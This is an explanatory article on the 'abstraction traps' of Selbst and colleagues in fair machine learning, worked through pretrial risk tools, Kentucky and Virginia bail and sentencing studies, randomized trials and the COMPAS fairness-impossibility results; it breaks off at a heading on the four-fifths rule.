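# Abstraction traps in formalizing fairness and safety for machine learning

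## What is the abstraction error in machine learning?

In machine learning, an abstraction error is the mistake of attributing to a model a property that only a larger system of people and institutions can have. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gave the mistake this name. It responded to researchers in fair machine learning, who wrote mathematical definitions of fairness and built algorithms to satisfy them. The paper argues that a court or an employer can be fair or unfair, but that a piece of software used inside the court cannot be, at least not on its own. It describes five ways in which researchers go wrong when they forget this. The objection may also apply to safety, because AI developers now publish safety figures, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses, that look much like the fairness figures from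 that field.

### Abstraction and reuse

In computer science, abstraction means treating a component as a black box, described only by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate. A programmer who calls a function to sort a list needs to know that it takes a list and returns it in order. She doesn't need to know which sorting method it uses or where the list came from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, abstraction in computing hides information without destroying it, and a lower level of a system has to handle whatever a higher level ignores. For example, programmers can ignore where a variable is stored in memory because another layer of software allocates the memory for them.

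Machine learning relies on the same habit. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has derived from past examples, rather than one that a programmer wrote. The software library scikit-learn shows how general this method is. *API design for machine learning software* (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013) explains that the library represents a problem as a table of numbers, with a row for each case and a column for each fact about it, plus a list of the outcomes to predict. Learning algorithms share a `fit` command, which derives a rule from the table, and those that make predictions also share a `predict` command, which applies the rule to new rows. A user can replace one algorithm with a quite different one by changing a single name in the code.

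Nothing in these commands depends on what the rows stand for. The same few lines will predict who defaults on a loan, commits another crime or turns out to be a bad employee, and a better algorithm for one of these problems can immediately be used for the others. Selbst and colleagues credit this removal of context with the spread of machine learning into so many fields.

A programmer can ignore memory because other software manages it, but no lower layer handles what a model's designer ignores about the court or lender using the model, such as how a judge will read its output.

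### The claim of the 2019 paper

The five authors came from several disciplines. Andrew Selbst is a legal scholar, and danah boyd studies technology and society. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian are computer scientists, and Janet Vertesi is a sociologist of science and technology. They presented the paper at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Atlanta in January 2019.

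"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" argues that fairness and justice are properties of whole "social and legal systems like employment and criminal justice". A technical tool is only one part of such a system, such as a court or a hiring process. The paper therefore considers it a category error, which it terms an abstraction error, to call a model fair apart from any social setting.

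The strength of this charge depends on what counts as a category error. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and applied it to sentences such as "Saturday is in bed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the most popular account of such sentences is that they are meaningless rather than false. If "this model is fair" were a mistake of that kind, nobody could measure a model's fairness even badly, and the whole field's work on it would be meaningless.

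Selbst and colleagues do not seem to go so far. They describe most individual contributions to the field as excellent on their own terms, and they hold that fairness can be analysed rigorously if the analysis includes people and institutions. A milder example from the same encyclopedia entry fits their meaning better: one may call a statue Romanesque, but hardly the lump of clay it was made from, because the word applies at a different level. On this reading, a statistic about a model's errors can be evidence about whether a court is fair, but it cannot settle the question.

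Some researchers who worked on the formulas had already made a similar point. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) compared several mathematical criteria of fairness and wrote that fairness itself is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. She added that a tool that meets a given criterion may still harm one group disproportionately, depending on how and where people use it.

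The 2019 paper criticises the field from within. It calls abstraction essential to computer science, and to machine learning in particular. The researchers who wrote it describe themselves as "invested in doing this work" and blame the field's limits on a technical worldview that they share. Two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had also co-written one of the papers it uses to illustrate the field's habits, a 2015 paper on a method for removing bias from training data. The 2019 paper also places itself in the tradition of Lucy Suchman, Phil Agre and others, who criticised an earlier wave of AI research on similar grounds in the 1990s.

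Other researchers adopted the vocabulary. In *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI*, Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues (2021) went through the traps to show where interviews and other qualitative methods could help developers, though they mentioned six traps and described only the original five. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, still cite the 2019 paper, as in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026).

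### A pretrial tool and its errors

Selbst and colleagues use the pretrial risk assessment tool as their running example. This is a model that scores a defendant's chance of missing court or being rearrested. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and many courts consult such a score.

One tool in use is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to predict a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The prediction of a missed court date uses four of these facts: a charge pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and an older missed hearing. Each carries points, and the tool converts the total into a score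 from 1 to 6, where a higher score means a greater chance of missing court. Before their courts start using the tool, local officials must write a table that matches scores to conditions of release, but the judge remains free to decide otherwise.

To see how often such a tool errs, suppose a court flags the defendants with the highest scores but releases all 1,000 defendants to await trial. Everyone is released in this example because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The numbers below are invented.

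| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Came to court | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. Here 200 of the 1,000 people missed court, so the base rate is 20%. A low figure is realistic, since Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites research showing that most people released before trial attend court.

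The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags, which is 200 of the 800 who came to court, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, which is 80 of the 200 who missed court, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 120 of 320, or 37.5%. The flag is informative, because flagged defendants missed court almost twice as often as defendants in general, but five out of every eight flagged defendants came to court.

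Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the two error rates stay the same but 400 of the 1,000 miss court, the tool flags 240 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600. Its precision rises to about 62%, although the tool has not improved. For the same reason, fairness metrics (formulas that compare a model's outputs or errors across groups) can conflict when the groups have different base rates.

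### Three frames

Every number in that table comes from comparing a flag with a court record. Whether such numbers can show that a tool is fair depends on the abstraction boundary, the line between what an analysis treats as the system and what it leaves out as context. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three places to draw this line, which they call frames.

The algorithmic frame is the narrowest. The analyst takes the recorded facts and outcomes as given and asks how well the model connects them, such as whether the score predicts missed hearings both for defendants in the original data and for new ones. Policy Research, a research organisation, tested the PSA this way in Pennington County, South Dakota, using 4,570 cases from June 2018 to December 2021. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness cannot be defined in this frame because its only goal is the best fit between facts and outcomes.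 They add that analysts often choose the facts and outcomes based on what data is available.

In the data frame, the analyst also examines the inputs and outputs. She can now check whether the tool works equally well for different groups, as Policy Research also did in Pennington County, or compare the false positive rates for Black and white defendants. She can also ask what the records stand for. The PSA's "failure to appear" means that a person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar, so a strict court and a lenient one could record different numbers of failures for identical behaviour. "New criminal arrest" likewise reflects what the police did as well as what the defendant did. Much of the research on fair machine learning belongs to this frame, which Selbst and colleagues regard as a real advance on the first.

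Selbst and colleagues object to an analysis that stops at the risk score. A courthouse with a risk tool is a sociotechnical system, made of people, institutions and technology, and its results depend on all of them. The sociotechnical frame therefore includes the judge, the local rules and the court. Within it, Selbst and colleagues would measure fairness by the court's decision instead of by a score from 1 to 6. The court can release the defendant on a promise to return, release the defendant on bail, or keep the defendant in jail.

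The data frame is enough to study how the 200 people whom the tool wrongly flagged in the table divide between groups. Studying what happens to people like them because of a flag requires the wider frame, which includes the court. A flag could lead to a reminder before the hearing, bail they cannot pay, or months in a cell. The outcome depends partly on the judge, and judges do not follow the scores consistently.

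"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" acknowledges that an analysis covering everyone and everything around the tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. The dispute is therefore over which parts of the surroundings an analyst can safely leave out. The traps the paper lists are omissions that do damage.

### The five traps

- The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion such as fairness is to hold, for instance by vouching for a score and leaving out the judge who reads it.
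- Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a method built for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail; the second setting may be as near as the next county's court.
- The formalism trap consists in taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a concept that is procedural (it depends on how people reached a decision), contextual and contestable.
- In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters, as when judges come to defer to a score because it looks rigorous.
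- The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best solution does not involve technology: a court could simply release most people charged with non-violent offences and score none of them.

Avoiding the framing trap can make a tool less portable. A designer who builds the judges and rules of one county into the model ends up with a tool that suits that county and perhaps no other, losing the portability that made machine learning attractive. Selbst and colleagues accept this result, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell the same fair tool to fifty states.

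### Two measures of safety

In AI safety, the refusal rate is the share of test requests, usually harmful ones, that a model declines to answer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that people conflate such rates with real-world outcomes.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of ability with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

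## Why can a fair score lead to unfair decisions?

A judge may follow a risk score for some defendants and set it aside for others, so a court's decisions can be wrong more often for one group even when the score is wrong equally often for both. Leaving the judge's response out of the analysis is known as the framing trap. Designers who include it can still fall into the ripple effect trap if they assume that the response will stay the same, because judges, defendants and officials all adjust to a tool over time.

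Selbst and colleagues consider a designer who guarantees that the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if a court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the tool's advice only part of the time is in effect using other cut-offs, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If she also departs from the advice more often in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may be useless. Such departures are lawful and common in the United States, where, according to Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk*, states have made these tools advisory.

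### Equal error rates, unequal detention

Suppose two groups of defendants, A and B, each include 800 people who would come to court if the judge released them. The tool wrongly flags 20% of these people in each group, so it passes a common fairness test, equal false positive rates. The judge overrides 40% of the wrong flags in group A and none in group B. She also detains 5% of the people in group B whom the tool correctly cleared.

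| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would come to court | 800 | 800 |
| The tool's wrong flags | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong flags that the judge overrides | 64 | 0 |
| Cleared people whom the judge detains anyway | 0 | 32 |
| Wrongful detentions | 96 (12%) | 192 (24%) |

A person in group B who would have come to court is twice as likely to wait for trial in jail, although the tool treated the groups identically.

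The general rule is short. Let *f* be the tool's false positive rate, *o* the share of its wrong flags that the judge overrides, and *d* the share of correctly cleared people whom she detains. The court's own false positive rate is then

*f*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *f*)*d*.

The result is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for group A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 for group B. Equal values of *f* guarantee equal results only when *o* and *d* are also the same for both groups, and an audit of the tool alone does not measure *o* or *d*.

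A court's decisions can also pass the fairness test when the tool's score fails it. If the tool wrongly flagged 20% of group A and 30% of group B, and the judge overrode a third of the wrong flags in group B and none in group A, the court would wrongly detain 20% of each group.

The judge does not have to be prejudiced to produce this result. Defendants in group A might, for example, have lawyers with more time to explain why a flag is wrong. A researcher has to study the court to find out what is happening, but she cannot fill in the bottom row of the table there, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

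### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011, a state law required judges to consider the assessment in every bail decision but left the decision to them. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effect in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose.

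According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the tool every time. Anyone who forecast the effect of the law from the tool's recommendations would therefore have greatly overestimated it.

The change that did occur faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. This reversal shows how the two traps differ. An analyst who measured how Kentucky's judges responded in late 2011 and built that response into her model would have avoided the framing trap, but four years later her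 model would have been wrong because the judges' behavior had changed.

Judges already had the scores, so it is not obvious why their decisions changed. Predictions and recommendations usually come together, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case where they were introduced separately. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see a defendant's risk level but received no recommendation. From then on, the state advised them not to set money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) if the score was below 14 on a scale from 0 to 24. The state made no such recommendation for defendants with higher scores, so Albright could use those defendants as a comparison group.

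Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Albright also looked at defendants close to the cut-off, since a person who scores 13 differs little from one who scores 14. Their rate rose by 6.2 points from 16%. The recommendation may not explain all of this rise, because the law also required judges to look at risk levels that some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in decisions without money bail near the cut-off to the recommendation.

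Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge can point to the legislature that wrote the state's advice only if she followed that advice rather than her own reading of the same score. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, since nobody asked the judges. If it is right, a tool's effect depends on how much protection from political blame a judge needs and whether the tool provides it, and the tool's error rates measure neither.

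The recommendation may also give judges less cover in some places than in others. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, rather than that individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently.

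In an invented example, one judge hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, all with the same score, and grants lenient bail to half of each group. Another judge hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants with that score and grants it to 30% of each group. Neither judge treats the races differently, but overall 46% of the white defendants and 34% of the Black defendants receive lenient bail.

Albright's 2025 version no longer presents the racial result among its findings, so that result deserves some caution. Stevenson found no effect of the Kentucky law on racial disparities. The two researchers studied somewhat different questions, since Albright compared the bail set for people with equal scores, which is not the same as whether they were released. Neither study settles how the law affected racial disparities.

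Kentucky also ran a programme that released low-level arrestees automatically, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%, while missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points.

Virginia used its tool at a later stage, felony sentencing. It piloted the tool in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that Virginia, like Kentucky, explicitly hoped to lock up fewer people. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores. The 2019 version of the study reports that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones. These changes did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

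Judges' discretion explains at least part of this. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that they had goals other than the tool's. For example, a judge may see a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy, while a tool counts it as a risk. Albright cites the Virginia study as further evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. As in Kentucky, judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time.

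### Two randomized trials

Other things change in a state besides its risk tool, which weakens before-and-after studies. A randomized trial avoids this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge the PSA only in randomly chosen cases, and defendants did not know whether the judge had it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, in which the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature.

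Random assignment avoids much of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom some unknown number *N* would behave well if the judge released them on a signature. Without the tool, the judge gives a signature bond to 600 of these people, and with it to 620. She has then wrongly imposed cash bail on *N* − 600 people in one half and *N* − 620 in the other. Random assignment makes *N* roughly equal in both halves, so the tool has spared about 20 people cash bail, whatever *N* is. Researchers can observe the 600 and the 620 because those people went free and their behaviour is on record. They can therefore tell whether the tool reduces the judge's errors, even though they can't tell how often she makes them.

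In Dane County, showing a judge the recommendation of a pretrial risk tool did not change her overall rate of errors. Her decisions agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when she had not seen it, and about 5.6 percentage points more often when she had. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool's recommendations. Measured against missed hearings and violent crime, those decisions would have been worse than the judge's, largely because the tool would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without having to pay.

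*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. It did find signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between them. The PSA does not use gender as an input, so if the result holds up, the gap widened purely because of how one judge read the scores. The evidence is only suggestive and comes from a single county.

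In a newer trial, which covers 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, the judge decides from a file, without a hearing or input from a lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges were usually harsher than the tool, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. The table gives the share of all cases in which judge and tool disagreed.

| | Dane County, without and with the PSA | Utah, without and with the PSA |
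|---|---|---|
| Tool stricter than judge | 20.7%, 17.1% | 5.0%, 5.6% |
| Judge stricter than tool | 9.4%, 7.4% | 52.7%, 46.1% |

In Utah, the tool recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. Judges who had not seen the recommendation made the same choice in roughly 20% of those cases, and judges who had seen it did so in roughly 28%. Seeing the recommendation made judges more lenient, but they still demanded cash from most of the people the tool recommended releasing without it.

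The PSA computes its scores the same way everywhere, but the courts had different judges, procedures and tables for turning scores into advice. The disagreement ran in opposite directions, which nobody could have worked out by inspecting the PSA.

Both trials recorded missed hearings and new arrests, but the comparisons above classify each case by the bail the judge set, not by whether the defendant stayed in jail. Some people pay cash bail and go home the same day, and others stay in jail despite a signature bond because immigration authorities have asked for custody of them. A study of wrongful detention in the strict sense would also have to count time in jail.

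### How a tool changes the court around it

The fading in Kentucky and Virginia is one ripple effect. Selbst and colleagues also worried about others, drawing on older research about what happens when organisations adopt new technology.

One reason is reactivity, which means that people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. Borrowers game their credit scores, and academics game their publication counts. The commercial risk tool COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Selbst and colleagues point out that a defendant can guess which answer looks bad, though they present this as a likely danger and not as something they observed.

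An invented example shows the effect of lying. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 have friends who have been arrested, and 30% of those 300 miss court, compared with 10% of the other 700. If everyone answers honestly, the question separates the two groups well. If half of the 300 deny having such friends, the "no" group grows to 850 people, of whom 115 miss court. Its true risk is then about 13.5%, but the tool still scores it at 10%, so the tool is less accurate. It also penalises honesty, because the 150 who told the truth get higher scores than the 150 equally risky people who lied.

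The PSA is harder for a defendant to game because it uses age and criminal records, but officials can react to it. A pending charge adds points, so a prosecutor who wants a defendant held has a new reason to leave an old charge open.

The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for the way groups use a new technology to defend or extend the power they already have. The sociologist Steve Barley watched two similar hospitals introduce CT scanners, and saw radiologists and technicians use the machines in their existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the images. In a court, a probation officer may advise the judge from personal observation of the defendant, and that opinion may count for less once a tool gives the judge a calculated score. Judges might also resist a private company's influence on their work.

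The same process can turn a tool against its original purpose. Selbst and colleagues imagine a county that adopts a tool to empty its jail, then elects a government that wants the jail full. Albright's distinction between prediction and advice shows how easily this could happen. The new officials could rewrite the table that links scores to conditions of release without changing the model, and every audit of the scores would give the same result as before.

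Finally, a court's values may drift towards whatever the tool measures. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score at sentencing is relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people away from the public. Judges may give that purpose more weight without deciding to, because it is the only one with a number.

Virginia offers a rough test of this, with mixed results. Judges did lengthen sentences for people with high scores, but they also departed from the advice in ways that suggest they had other goals, and they seem to have relied on it less over time. In both states, the courts' existing habits weakened the tool's effect more than the tool changed those habits. This is still a ripple effect that matters to a designer, because the system changed after she measured it, but it is a different danger from a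 court surrendering its judgement to a machine.

### Can designers model the response?

A computer scientist may reply that these problems call for better models, not fewer. If judges and defendants respond to a score, the designer can model their responses mathematically. Selbst and colleagues agree in part, provided the model includes the people. Researchers have built several such theories, each suited to a different part of the problem.

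Work on fairness under composition addresses the framing trap most directly. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2019) proved that components that each satisfy a formal definition of fairness can form an unfair system when combined. In the judge-override example, the tool and the judge are the components, and the formula for the court's false positive rate is a small composition result. The formula is hard to use because it requires *o* and *d* for each group, which are rates among people who would have come to court, including some whom the judge detained. A randomized trial can show how a tool changes these errors without showing how large they are. The formula also treats *o* and *d* as fixed.

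*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the designer publishes a rule and people then alter their own data if the reward is worth the effort or expense. The designer anticipates this gaming when choosing the rule.

Suppose a lender wants customers who have at least five accounts in good standing. A loan is worth two units of effort to an applicant, and opening an extra account just for show takes one unit. If the lender sets the bar at five, people with three or four accounts will open more and pass. So it sets the bar at seven. Applicants with five or six real accounts can still reach it, and those with four won't bother, so the lender gets the customers it wanted. But if opening an account takes poorer applicants 1.5 units, those with five real accounts would need three units of effort to get a loan worth two. They will go without the loan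 even though they have the five accounts the lender wanted.

The model captures this unfairness well if the designer knows each group's costs. It also assumes that people know the rule and calculate their best response, but a frightened person filling in a form on the night of an arrest may not know the rule or make that calculation.

Performative prediction is the most general of these theories. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a forecast can change what it forecasts. The data therefore come from a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on the model in use, *θ*, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges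 to such a model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the model.

A stable model may still be a bad one. A court might attach stricter conditions to higher scores, such as frequent check-ins during working hours. These conditions cause some people to lose their jobs and miss more hearings. In this example, 12% of defendants would miss court without any conditions, and each 10 points of predicted risk add 4 points to the real rate, so a prediction of *p* produces a real rate of 0.12 + 0.4*p*. If the tool first predicts 12%, the real rate is 16.8%. The designer retrains the tool on the new data, it predicts 16.8%, and the rate rises to 18.7%. With further retraining, the prediction and the real rate both settle at 20%. An auditor would then find the tool perfectly accurate, although the court's conditions cause two fifths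 of the missed hearings.

If the court imposes these conditions only on group B, the records will show a base rate of 12% for A and 20% for B, even though both groups would miss court equally often without them. An accurate tool will therefore score B as riskier. An analyst working in the data frame would mistake the gap for a difference between the defendants themselves.

This improves on an analysis that treats base rates as given. But the basic theory assumes that the response depends only on the model now in use, and Kentucky's judges responded differently to their tool in 2016 than in 2011. Later versions of the theory allow for this by letting the response depend on the past. Those versions still need data on how people respond, which a designer can hardly get until someone uses the tool, at least in a pilot. The theory also takes the definition of an error as given, so it doesn't cover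 a government that changes what it wants from a tool.

Imai and colleagues try to make more of that choice explicit. An ordinary risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene. It therefore gives the same score to someone whom cash bail would keep from reoffending and someone who would reoffend in any case. It also fails to identify people who would reoffend only if the court imposed bail. The "triage scores" that Imai and colleagues propose would account for what happens under each decision and let officials weigh each result, including the regret of detaining someone who would have done no harm.

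To estimate these quantities, researchers must assume they know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The assumption is plausible in Utah, where they had the same files as the judge, including the arresting officer's sworn statement. It would be much harder to defend in a courtroom where the judge also sees the defendant's face and hears a lawyer. Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for any court, and anyone who did would first have to decide how bad a needless week in jail is compared with a missed hearing.

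## What is lost when fairness is written as a formula?

Fairness metrics depend on choices that people have to make. Selbst and colleagues make two separate claims when they describe the formalism trap, which is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole of fairness. The first is that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. The second, stronger claim is that perhaps no mathematical definition captures fairness at all. A researcher could accept the first claim and still believe that one of the definitions is right.

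### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between definitions concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool whose questionnaire asked about a defendant's friends. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored, counting any score above 4 as high risk.

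As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk COMPAS score. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were only about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded with a different measure, the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended. This share was about the same for both races, a property known as predictive parity. Another group of researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

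The two sides did not disagree about the data. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and confirmed both findings. COMPAS's precision was about equal for the two races at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Some critics had argued that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that 7 would be better, but the error rates still differed greatly at 7.

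ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and counted how many the tool had flagged, a figure that a defendant with no intention of committing a crime has reason to care about. Northpointe instead counted how many of the flagged people reoffended, which matters to a judge with a high score in front of her.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova derived an equation that explains the result. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let FPR and FNR be the tool's false positive and false negative rates in that group. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the tool's precision there. In a group of *N* people:

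1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them.
2. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If precision is 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

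Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The second and third terms multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first term is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the false positive rates are 40% and about 17%. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
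| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. She could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep its precision at 60%, but the tool would then miss 74% of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 40% in group B. For the tool to still miss only 40% in group A, its precision there would have to rise to 78%. That would require better information about group A, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

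In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for both races, these base rates would have made its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because its false negative rate was lower for Black defendants.

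Chouldechova's equation concerns tools that either flag a person or do not. In the same period, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
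- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. To see why, let *y* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives

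*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. This requires perfect prediction, with a score of 100% for everyone who has the outcome and 0% for everyone else.

The exceptions are little help in practice. Nobody can predict missed hearings or crimes perfectly. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same number, but that is useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of the exceptions. A judge who estimated risks in her head, without a computer, would face the same limits.

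### Who makes the choice?

The theorem rules out some combinations of conditions but gives no reason to keep one condition over another. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice must come from the social setting. If a résumé-screening program wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses her chance at the job, but if it wrongly passes her, the employer only wastes an interview. In criminal justice, Selbst and colleagues would worry most about wrongly flagging people, which can keep them locked up. They accept that others may weigh these errors differently.

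An economist might object that we can still make the choice mathematically, by finding the rule that does the least total harm. If a court considers failing to flag a person who reoffends *c* times as bad as flagging one who doesn't, it does the least harm by flagging everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*).

But someone has to choose a value for *c*. Chouldechova cites estimates that run from 2.6 to more than 15. The cut-off is 28% when *c* is 2.6 and about 6% when *c* is 15. The lower cut-off would probably mean flagging almost everyone in a place like Broward County. Minimising total harm also ignores how the harm is divided between groups, so a court that adopts this rule is taking a position on fairness.

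### What a table of outcomes leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on which errors matter most, Selbst and colleagues doubt that the resulting formula would describe fairness. They give three reasons.

First, fairness is partly procedural. It is illegal to fire a woman because of her sex but legal to fire her for stealing, yet both firings look identical in a table of outcomes.

Some mathematical definitions are meant to capture this difference. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This is much closer to the legal question than a comparison of rates, but it requires a model of what else would have been different. A Black applicant's school, neighbourhood and earlier jobs may all reflect how other people have treated his race. To decide which of these to change in the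 imagined case, the analyst must judge what counts as discrimination.

Fairness also depends on context. Selbst and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who points out that people draw distinctions all the time and that only the cultural context shows which are wrong. A theatre may consider only women for the part of Lady Macbeth, but few people would accept it selling tickets only to women, although the selection rates are the same. American law also has different rules for different characteristics, such as race and disability, and for different areas of life, such as school and housing.

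Finally, fairness is contestable. Legislatures, courts and political movements change what counts as discrimination, and Selbst and colleagues consider this freedom to revise shared norms part of a liberal society. A programmer who writes one definition into code takes a side on what counts as fair, often without any public process.

### The four-fifths rule

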